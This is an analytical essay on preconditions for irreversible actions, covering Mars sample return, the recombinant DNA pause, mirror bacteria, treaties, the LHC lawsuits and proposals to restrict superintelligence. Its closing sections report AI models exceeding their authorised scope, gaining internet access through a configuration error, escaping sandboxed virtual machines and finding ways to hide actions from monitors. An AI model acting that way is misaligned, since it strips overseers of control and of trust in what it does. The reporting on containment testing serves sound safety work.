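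This design seems sound. The careful argument takes place while there is time for it, the controllers have only fairly simple checks to make, and if they withhold release, the samples stay away from the Earth. (NASA's standard also requires an estimate of how likely the discarded hardware is to hit the Earth within 100 years.) The design is weak when a fault occurs that nobody listed in advance. It would be safest to block the release after any unlisted fault, but then the mission might lose all its samples because of a broken sensor. The controllers, who had worked for years to bring the samples home, would be under great pressure to decide that the fault didn't matter.

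The same default would not work for people, because NASA cannot sterilise a crew returning from Mars or leave them in orbit around the Sun. The open hatch of Apollo 11 suggests that NASA would put a crew's lives before containment if the two conflicted.

### Where the American and Chinese missions stand

Congress ended the American programme before the review could reach a decision. Scientific American's *Mars sample that may contain evidence of life might never come home* reports that a spending package passed by the House of Representatives on 8 January 2026 removed almost all funding for future missions. Universe Today's *NASA's Mars Sample Return Is Dead, Paving The Way For China* quotes lawmakers as saying that their agreement "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program", though it kept a little money for related technology. According to *Mars Sample Return*, on the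 website Space Odyssey Hub, the president signed the bill on 23 January and ESA abandoned the programme in March.

Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead* notes that the programme had suffered long delays and rising costs. More than 30 samples remain on Mars, including one that NASA called the clearest sign of life found there so far. The cancellation is therefore little evidence of whether the approval procedure would have worked, but it does show that the project could still be stopped after several years of preparation.

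NASA's focus has moved from returning samples from Mars to sending people there. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status*, a January presentation by Benardini, Lalime and colleagues (2026), lists "Moon-to-Mars" as the office's first priority and omits Mars Sample Return from its missions. It marks an interim directive on biological protection for crewed missions to Mars as cancelled. The rule for robotic missions, which makes protecting the Earth from returned samples the highest priority, was due to expire on 24 September 2026 unless NASA renewed it.

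China may now be the first country to bring back samples from Mars. It plans to launch its Tianwen-3 mission around 2028 and return the samples around 2031. Chinese scientists have said they will follow international planetary protection guidelines, which come from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific organisation. The National Academies note that these guidelines are not legally binding, although space agencies have largely complied with them. It is not publicly clear who outside the Tianwen-3 programme will examine its containment plans, or whether those reviewers could refuse to let the capsule land.

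### What Kennedy's model gets right and wrong

Under the 1963 procedure, everyone knows who is responsible, because the president has to approve the most dangerous experiments and can stop any of them by refusing. A committee can spread the blame for a bad decision so widely that nobody feels responsible, as the officials dealing with the Christmas Island pipistrelle did. The science adviser's power to order more study is equally useful when the evidence is too weak to approve or reject an experiment.

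The arrangement also gives two people a chance to catch a mistake. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, a harmful action looks good to one party 15.9 per cent of the time. If the agency and the president judge independently and both must approve, it goes ahead only 2.5 per cent of the time. The second approval also reduces the chance that a beneficial action goes ahead, from 84 per cent to 71. But the agency writes the evaluation that the president's adviser reads. If the adviser just accepts it, the president repeats the agency's mistakes and the second approval adds nothing. The protection therefore depends heavily on the independent study, which Kennedy made optional. NASA's current rule for sample returns is better in this respect because it calls for an independent review of the safety case.

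The president may want the project too. Kennedy had promised to land people on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, and his successors inherited the promise. It's hard to imagine President Nixon cancelling Apollo 11 in July 1969 because of doubts about a hatch. The Interagency Committee partly offset this pressure by including officials whose job was to protect farms and public health, and who weren't responsible for flying the mission.

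The White House classified Kennedy's memorandum as confidential, and he promised the public an explanation only after approving an experiment, so outside critics could have corrected the evaluation only by accident. Some military details need to stay secret, but there is no such need for the argument that a container of Martian rock will survive a crash. The environmental statement that the 1977 directive requires is an improvement, because outsiders can read it and object before the decision.

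The gap in oversight of private missions has grown as companies plan their own flights to Mars. Locke and colleagues found that NASA has no legal mandate to make companies follow its rules. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses spacecraft returning to Earth, but the National Academies found no explicit guidance on whether the agency can review a company's plans for containing samples. A company could in theory bring back Martian soil without following the procedure that binds NASA.

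Other countries have no vote at any stage. Britain had none on the test that damaged Ariel 1, and the United States has none on Tianwen-3. Giving every government a veto would probably end sample return, but the government running a mission could improve its decision without going that far. It could publish the full safety case before the spacecraft leaves Mars orbit, let foreign biologists question it, and answer their objections in writing. The spacecraft can wait at Mars for the next departure window, so the reviewers would have time to read the replies.

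## Moratoria, treaties and courts across borders

The White House can make NASA follow a procedure because it appoints NASA's head and can hold back its missions. No institution has similar power over every laboratory, company and country. Others can enforce a precondition on a party that doesn't accept it only if they can find out what that party is doing and stop it. Scientists have tried moratoria, governments have tried treaties, and citizens have gone to court.

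### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria that copied it as they multiplied. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other was joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For work with other animal DNA, the scientists asked only for caution.

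The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, this included using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists still held back a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued rules that its grant holders had to follow. The conference influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East.

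There is no known breach of the 1974 pause, although nobody inspected laboratories to look for one. Compliance was feasible because few laboratories had the necessary enzymes and skills, and most of them depended on public money. The scientists who proposed the pause also gave up their own experiments, and Berg had already shelved one with a monkey virus. Above all, they asked for a short delay, with a meeting planned to decide what came next. A researcher who complied would lose a few months, as would most rivals.

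Even after Asilomar, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976 while a panel of residents studied the risks. The council had authority over the buildings where the work would take place, though it had no expertise in molecular biology.

### The appeal against mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, said that nobody should create one unless "compelling evidence" emerged that it would not be dangerous (Chemistry World, *Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts*).

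Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists said they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after working through the risks in a 299-page report.

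The danger is uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. It would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have also noted that its reversed structure might hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

The appeal amounts to a precondition for making a mirror bacterium, and the clear default is that nobody makes one. Researchers can gather some of the evidence without making one, for example by testing how mirror molecules interact with the immune system. But the appeal has no approving body, so if the tests were reassuring, one laboratory might call the evidence compelling while the rest disagreed.

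The trigger is also difficult to set. RAND, an American research institute, warned in a 2026 report that the first successful experiment may also be the point at which containment becomes impossible, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. A rule that applied only to the finished organism would therefore leave no margin for error. But a rule covering all mirror molecules would block useful medicines, since such molecules can last longer in the body. One possible trigger is the building of a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. This would be a direct step towards a mirror organism, according to РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя*.

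By autumn 2026 the appeal had considerable support but little legal force. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a global moratorium, and two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, had said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, followed by regulation of the key technologies. РБК-Україна says that a US government document mentions mirror organisms and that restrictions may follow, but this is unconfirmed.

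So far people have had to give up little under the moratorium, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium. The scientists think that ability is at least a decade away. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they do not believe anyone is actively pursuing it, although RAND notes that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, supports caution but doubts that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus.

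This appeal will be tested most when many laboratories can finish the work. It asks for restraint with no end date, whereas the researchers of 1974 paused their work for months. Gene editing shows how such an appeal can fail. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until there was evidence of safety and broad public agreement. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison only afterwards.

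### What the treaties require

Governments can turn an appeal into law, at least for themselves. Several agreements already cover some of the actions in question.

| Agreement | What governments should do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity, 2010 decision on geoengineering | Allow no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until science justifies it and they have considered the risks; small controlled studies are exempt | Non-binding |
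| Convention on Biological Diversity, 2018 decision on gene drives | Consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures to manage the risks | Non-binding |
| London Protocol, 2013 amendment on marine geoengineering | Forbid listed activities at sea unless the rules allow a permit | Binding only on countries that accept it, once enough have done so |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IX | Consult other countries before an activity that might harmfully interfere with theirs in space | Binding, in force since 1967 |
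| *Pulp Mills* judgment, 2010 | Assess industrial projects that risk significant harm across a border | Recognises a duty under general international law |
| High seas agreement, 2023 | Screen activities under their control that may affect the high seas, and assess the more serious ones | Binding on its members, in force since January 2026 |

The 2010 decision invites governments to "consider the guidance" according to their national circumstances, though campaigners often call it a moratorium. Its key passage says that governments should ensure that "no climate-related geo-engineering activities that may affect biodiversity take place" until the conditions are met. It does not appoint anyone to decide whether the science is adequate, so each government decides for itself. The United States has never joined the convention.

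The 2018 decision on gene drives is similarly loosely worded. Under it, governments should, where appropriate, ensure that the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities is "sought or obtained". On a literal reading, a government could ask a community for consent, be refused and still meet the condition.

An incident in July 2012 showed how little a non-binding decision can do. A company working with a village on the Canadian island group of Haida Gwaii dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific from a fishing boat to make plankton bloom, hoping to increase salmon stocks and earn money from the carbon that the plankton absorbed. The public learned of it in October, and the Canadian authorities investigated after the iron was already in the sea.

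A year later the members of the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted their amendment. Countries that accept it may issue permits for adding iron or other nutrients to the ocean only for genuine scientific research. It takes effect once two-thirds of the protocol's members have accepted it, but after ten years only about half a dozen of more than fifty had. Such a rule matters most for the government least willing to accept it.

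Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which has applied to the main space powers for decades, requires a country to consult others before an activity if it has reason to expect interference with their activities in space. The country planning the activity makes that judgement itself. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile without consulting anyone, leaving thousands of fragments in orbit. Other governments protested, but none took China to court. The duty to consult would not clearly apply to a capsule of Martian soil that endangered people on the ground, because it covers only interference with activities in space. Article IX also requires countries to avoid harming the Earth's environment with material from space, but lets them choose the precautions.

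In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina sued Uruguay at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between countries. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on a river the countries share without first giving the river's joint commission the notice that a treaty required. In 2006 the court refused to halt construction while it heard the case, and one mill opened in 2007. In 2010 the court ruled that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify but not its duty to prevent pollution. It treated the ruling itself as a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept running.

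This was a reasonable result for a mill that people could still modify or close. If Uruguay had released a gene drive, a ruling four years after the complaint would have come too late to stop it from spreading. The judges also left each country to decide what its environmental assessment should contain. They could hear the case only because both countries had accepted the court's authority over disputes about the river.

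The high seas agreement has a better trigger for review than most. A government must screen an activity if it may have "more than a minor or transitory effect", or if its effects are unknown or poorly understood. The second condition covers new techniques that nobody thought to list. If the activity might cause substantial pollution or significant harmful changes, the government must carry out a full assessment, publish it and consider comments from others before deciding for itself whether to allow the activity.

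In all six cases, the government responsible for the activity decides whether to approve it, and none of the treaties provides an outside body that can refuse permission. The treaties can improve the government's decision by requiring evidence, and they give other countries a legal reason to object.

The UN Security Council has wider powers because its binding decisions apply to every UN member, including those that object. Its Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every country to ban the creation of mirror bacteria. But any of the five permanent members could veto it, or later veto any penalty for breaking it.

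### Why no court stopped the collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was a highly visible project. It occupies a 27-kilometre tunnel, 20 governments paid for it, and CERN announced the starting date. Opponents who feared it might make dangerous black holes sued in several places, but no court heard the competing experts and decided whether the machine was safe.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes the main attempts to stop the launch of CERN's collider in court. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because CERN's treaty with Switzerland protects it from legal action there. The European Court of Human Rights refused to stop the launch in a short email that gave no reasons. According to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*, the European court had yet to rule on the claim that the experiment violated the right to life.

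Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii, arguing that the US agencies helping to fund the Large Hadron Collider should first have written an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in September 2008 because American involvement was too small to bring the project under the law requiring such statements. But she wrote that the debate mattered "to more than just the physicists".

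Wagner appealed and lost again. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) explains that a plaintiff needs standing, which means showing a credible threat of harm that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Wagner had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm". The US government was only an observer on CERN's council and had no control over the machine, and nobody had properly served CERN. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), in a brief for a group of physicists, pointed out that the United States supplied only a tenth of the money, so withdrawing it would not stop the project.

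The rule against speculative fears protects courts from suits over imaginary harms, but it is badly suited to unprecedented acts, because any harm from them is speculative until it happens. Courts also require that a ruling be able to help, which is a problem for international projects because there may be no single member with the power to stop them.

Johnson thinks a suit in Illinois might have overcome the problem of jurisdiction. CERN's immunity came from treaties with European countries and would not have protected it in an American court. CERN also relied on Fermilab, near Chicago, to process some of the collider's data, which gave it a substantial connection with Illinois. But an Illinois judge would have had trouble enforcing an order in Geneva, where CERN's grounds and buildings are legally inviolable. The judge could have put pressure on the American laboratories working with CERN,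 which might have delayed the research without stopping the collisions.

### How a judge might assess the danger

American courts can sometimes forbid an act just because it is too risky. In a 1946 case that Johnson discusses, a railway wanted to stop a Kentucky coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the hillside might slide onto a train. A lower court thought this too unlikely, but the appeals court disagreed and said that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

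Courts can also order a temporary halt before a full trial if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more without the halt than the defendant would with it. The end of the world outweighs a delay to an experiment, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious. A judge might have to assess physics that many physicists cannot follow and decide this within ten days of the suit.

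Cost-benefit analysis doesn't help much, because it can support almost any verdict. Johnson values each life at $5 million and multiplies by six billion people, which gives a loss of $30 quadrillion. A one-in-a-billion risk of that loss has an expected cost of $30 million. If he instead counts everyone who might live during the next five billion years, the expected cost of the same risk rises to nearly $4 quadrillion. But American common law awards no damages for death itself, so an instant end to humanity might cost nothing.

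Johnson suggests that judges should instead assess how far they can trust the people and reasoning behind the safety case. He proposes four lines of inquiry:

- whether the underlying theory is new or still changing;
- whether there may be mistakes in the calculations, data or assumptions;
- whether group loyalty or an organisation's culture may have led people to overlook a danger;
- whether the experts' careers or funding depend on the answer.

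Judges have experience with questions like these. The investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* space shuttle disaster blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that broke the heat shield, and a court could have examined that culture without understanding aerodynamics. It could also have ordered people to testify and hand over documents, which an outside critic cannot do.

In his later work, Johnson adds that judges could check whether experts are consistent. The physicist Lisa Randall considered the danger from the LHC negligible, but when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that even unlikely events need attention if they could do enough damage. A judge could ask her why the same caution should not apply to physics. She might have a good answer, because physicists can check their theories against nature more thoroughly than economists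 can, but she would have to give it under questioning.

The questions in Johnson's test help a judge estimate the chance that a safety argument is flawed, but they give little guidance on how likely disaster would be if it were. Nearly every large experiment at the frontier of science involves new theory, long calculations and ambitious people, so the test could raise doubts about a harmless telescope as easily as about a dangerous collider. Johnson takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the LHC.

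### The German court's objection

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the strongest reasons for judicial restraint in BVerfG (2010). A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to use its seat on CERN's council to keep the collider's energy at the level of older machines. Even if she had won, Germany had only one of the council's 20 votes.

The judges accepted that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that current science and technology must practically rule out an apocalyptic result. If scientists are seriously debating such a danger, or cannot fully rule it out, a government taking part in the project may have to withdraw.

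The judges still rejected her complaint because she had not coherently explained how the disaster could happen. Some of her ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", had not appeared in a scientific publication or been worked out even in outline. The judges said she could not make up for this by pointing to the size of the harm or by demanding that the government disprove her warning, because that would let anyone block any experiment by inventing a disaster to fit it. They also held that weighing scientific disputes is the executive's job, and that courts should check how it did so without substituting their own view.

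Requiring a coherent mechanism would fill part of the gap in Johnson's method. A court could first ask the plaintiff for a published, testable account of how the harm would occur, which would exclude most invented dangers. If the plaintiff provided one, the judge could use Johnson's questions to decide how far to trust the experts who dismissed it. The black-hole worry would have had a fair chance of passing the first step because it started from published theory, while a claim about an atto-quasar would not.

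The German approach is weak because the executive may just repeat what the project's own experts say. When a higher administrative court in Münster rejected a related claim in 2012, it relied on CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. Judges who defer to a government that defers to CERN add very little independent scrutiny. Without deciding the physics themselves, they could, for example, require the government to get a review from scientists outside CERN.

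Any lawsuit of this kind has a timing problem. Weeks before the launch, CERN's John Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument was to get the collider working. Johnson points out that this would prove nothing, because in the feared scenarios a black hole might grow unnoticed inside the Earth for a very long time. But once the collider had run, a court could no longer prevent any harm the first collisions had caused. Courts therefore have to start reviewing an irreversible act well before it happens, ideally when the safety report appears, and the act has to wait for the ruling.

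### What makes a precondition enforceable

The unilateralist's curse makes restraint harder to maintain as more parties become able to act. If each laboratory independently had a 99 per cent chance of respecting a moratorium, ten would probably all comply, but the chance that all 500 would comply in a group of that size would be below 1 per cent. Persuading laboratories to be more careful helps, but keeping the number of capable laboratories small may help more.

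Some irreversible actions require rare materials or large sites, which limits how many actors can take them and makes preparations easier to detect. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide. Cooling the planet by a degree would take millions of tonnes of material a year and many flights to the stratosphere, which would be visible to satellites and other governments. Proposals for AI treaties similarly rely on the fact that training the most capable models takes large data centres and specialised chips.

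Visible effects are useful only if they appear while people can still stop the damage. An aerosol programme discovered after a year would be offsetting very little warming, so other countries would have time to negotiate, threaten or cut off supplies. Someone could carry gene-drive mosquitoes in a small box and release them at night, and by the time a survey found the drive, it might have spread too far to remove. A mirror bacterium would be worse in this respect, because it could leak from a laboratory by accident.

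When an act is easy to hide, enforcement has to focus on the steps before it. The Straits Times article recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. If making a mirror bacterium took five suspicious purchases and suppliers had a 30 per cent chance of spotting each one, they would catch the buyer 83 per cent of the time. But one supplier that did no screening could sell the buyer all five. A screening rule therefore has to cover nearly every supplier in the world, and RAND warns that the materials for mirror life are available globally. This is partly why RAND wants the United States to work with China as well as with its allies.

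Detection also has to lead to consequences the violator cares about. Seismographs picked up all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the Security Council imposed sanctions, but the country kept its weapons. A university laboratory is easier to influence because it depends on grants, permits and its host government. A private company with its own money doesn't need the grants, and it can move to a country that issues permits more freely.

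Penalties are least effective against people who are sure they are right. RAND expects that some scientists might make mirror life because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risks. Such scientists expect fame rather than punishment. A funder or supplier can still stop them by refusing to help, whatever they believe.

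## Preconditions for building superintelligence

The best-known precondition proposed for AI is in the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group whose president is Max Tegmark. Its signatories want nobody to develop superintelligence until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports going ahead. According to the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

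The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The proposal sets a clear default that nobody builds superintelligence. But like the appeal against mirror bacteria, it has no approving body, and its one sentence gives no way to measure either condition.

### Scientific consensus

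Anyone applying the first condition would have to decide whose opinion counts, what to ask them and how many must agree. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. Of these researchers, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest did not necessarily think such AI would be safe, since even a 9 per cent chance would worry almost everyone. The researchers were nowhere near the consensus that the statement requires.

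A survey about AI in general is a poor test because the risk depends on the particular system and who is building it. A more workable test might give a named panel the developer's safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The panel could approve if, for example, nine in ten members put the chance of losing control below 1 in 10,000. But they would have no accepted way to calculate that chance, and the "Compton constant" has the same problem. Independent members would also be scarce. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and many of them work for the companies that would be asking for approval.

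Saying that something "will be done safely" also involves predicting how people will behave. Researchers could agree that a method works without agreeing that a company in a hurry would use it properly.

Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete signs that a halt could end. They would look for a strong field of alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has solved alignment problems for years, and for agreement that its methods work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project. People could still dispute whether these signs are present, but an inspector can examine a record of several years more easily than the general opinion of a profession.

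### Public support

The institute released a poll of Americans along with the statement. In it, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summarised the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow from the poll, since a person can reject unregulated development and still want light rules and fast progress.

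The 64 per cent figure is good evidence of support for a precondition but much weaker evidence about the second condition, because people who want to wait for scientists to agree might then say either yes or no. The poll also covered only one country, with about 4 per cent of the world's population. The dangers would fall on everyone, while the first benefits might go mostly to the United States or China, so a vote in either country would over-represent the people who might benefit first.

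It is also unclear what kind of public assent should count. Polls are cheap, but their results can change with the wording of the question. Referendums are more formal, but few countries hold them on technical matters. Advertising could influence either one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, remembers people there saying that the company needed to "sell the public" on advanced AI, or else people would not let it be built. A sensible rule would at least require the public vote to take place after an independent panel has published its findings, and not during an advertising campaign.

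### Objections to the statement

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reports the main arguments over it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can first make their shared aim known and then work out the details. Tegmark compared the statement to early calls for a ban on child labour, which came before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement.

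Ball seems right about this, because the definition of superintelligence determines when the whole procedure applies, and people already use several. The statement concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement requires only "most cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, is much broader. It includes any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that several products already on sale meet that definition.

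A commenter on Mowshowitz's post raised a different problem by asking whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. If none had, the prohibition would never end. The comment has some force against requiring public support, since people have objected to nearly every new technology, but less against requiring safety. Drugs and airliners pass a safety review before they go on sale, and regulators do not ask for proof that the risk is zero. Mowshowitz, too, asks only that the risk be reduced to an acceptable level.

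Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence forever. The requirement to wait for proof of safety worried him, because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the requirement was a compromise. But the requirement is hard to meet, because a trial of superintelligence might not stay contained, whereas a drug trial puts only a limited number of volunteers at risk. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from weaker systems. If the prohibition also stopped research on those systems, nobody could collect the evidence needed to lift it.

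Sanders and Casar avoid this problem by proposing an actual ban. Their bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI development only until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says it is unlikely to pass Congress.

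Ball's last objection was that without worldwide coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that a body powerful enough to prevent this would itself be dangerous. Mowshowitz denies that these are the only two choices. Whether he is right depends on how much a prohibition would have to control.

### What it would take to enforce a prohibition

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement that would put the statement into effect. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an executive council, which other powerful states could join later.

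The agreement would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² they would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about four and five times that much computation to train, respectively. People could keep using existing models.

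Inspectors would enforce the limits by monitoring chips. Intelligence agencies and police would first find existing specialised chips, using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Nobody could then keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

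The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁴. Dangerous AI might eventually be possible on ordinary home computers. So the coalition would prohibit work on more capable general models, interview researchers, and restrict medium-sized training runs to approved methods. Self-driving cars and other narrow uses would be exempt.

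The coalition would begin with export controls on chips against countries that refused to take part. If it learned of an attempt to build superintelligence, it would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and might then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

Ball was right that all this takes a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. But they think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Their plan could last decades. Given Bostrom's reckoning of the lives lost to delay, such a long halt is hard to justify unless it removes a large risk. They think the risk is large, and their institute has long argued that superintelligence built with anything like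 present methods would kill everyone. A reader who puts the risk at 1 per cent would probably want a shorter halt and fewer inspectors.

The council is the weak point of the procedure. Its first two members would be the governments with the most to gain from superintelligence, and they would presumably decide when the world was ready for it. But no agreement could be enforced if either of them rejected it, so it is hard to see who else could have the final say.

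### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Until governments act, the nearest thing to a precondition is a developer's own policy. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause if a model became dangerous before suitable safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

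Anthropic's reason was that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Lawfare quotes an earlier version of this reasoning, in which the company calls its work "a calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. The change was at least candid, since a company under that much pressure might have broken the original promise anyway. But it replaced a condition about safeguards with one about rivals, and Anthropic itself judges how close those rivals are.

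OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels called High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must have them during development too. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

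The Critical level was first tested with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned training run of one kind until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities.

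In practice, reaching the Critical threshold affected how OpenAI released the model, not whether it did. This may have been reasonable, since a model that refuses such requests is less dangerous than one that doesn't. But OpenAI set the threshold, tested the model, judged the safeguards and earned the revenue, and no outside body had the power to block the release.

### The pause in September

Later that month another OpenAI model, still in research, used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

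The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before ending the pause, OpenAI cut the training environment off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to break out of it. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program) and found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

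This was a real precondition, because the system could fail its test and did. Outsiders had little part in it, though. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs. Training had been under way for three weeks when they published the report.

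### What the two companies proposed in November

On 30 November the leaders of both companies published proposals within hours of each other. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building a more powerful system, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. This amounts to requiring a safety case before training, much earlier than a review before release.

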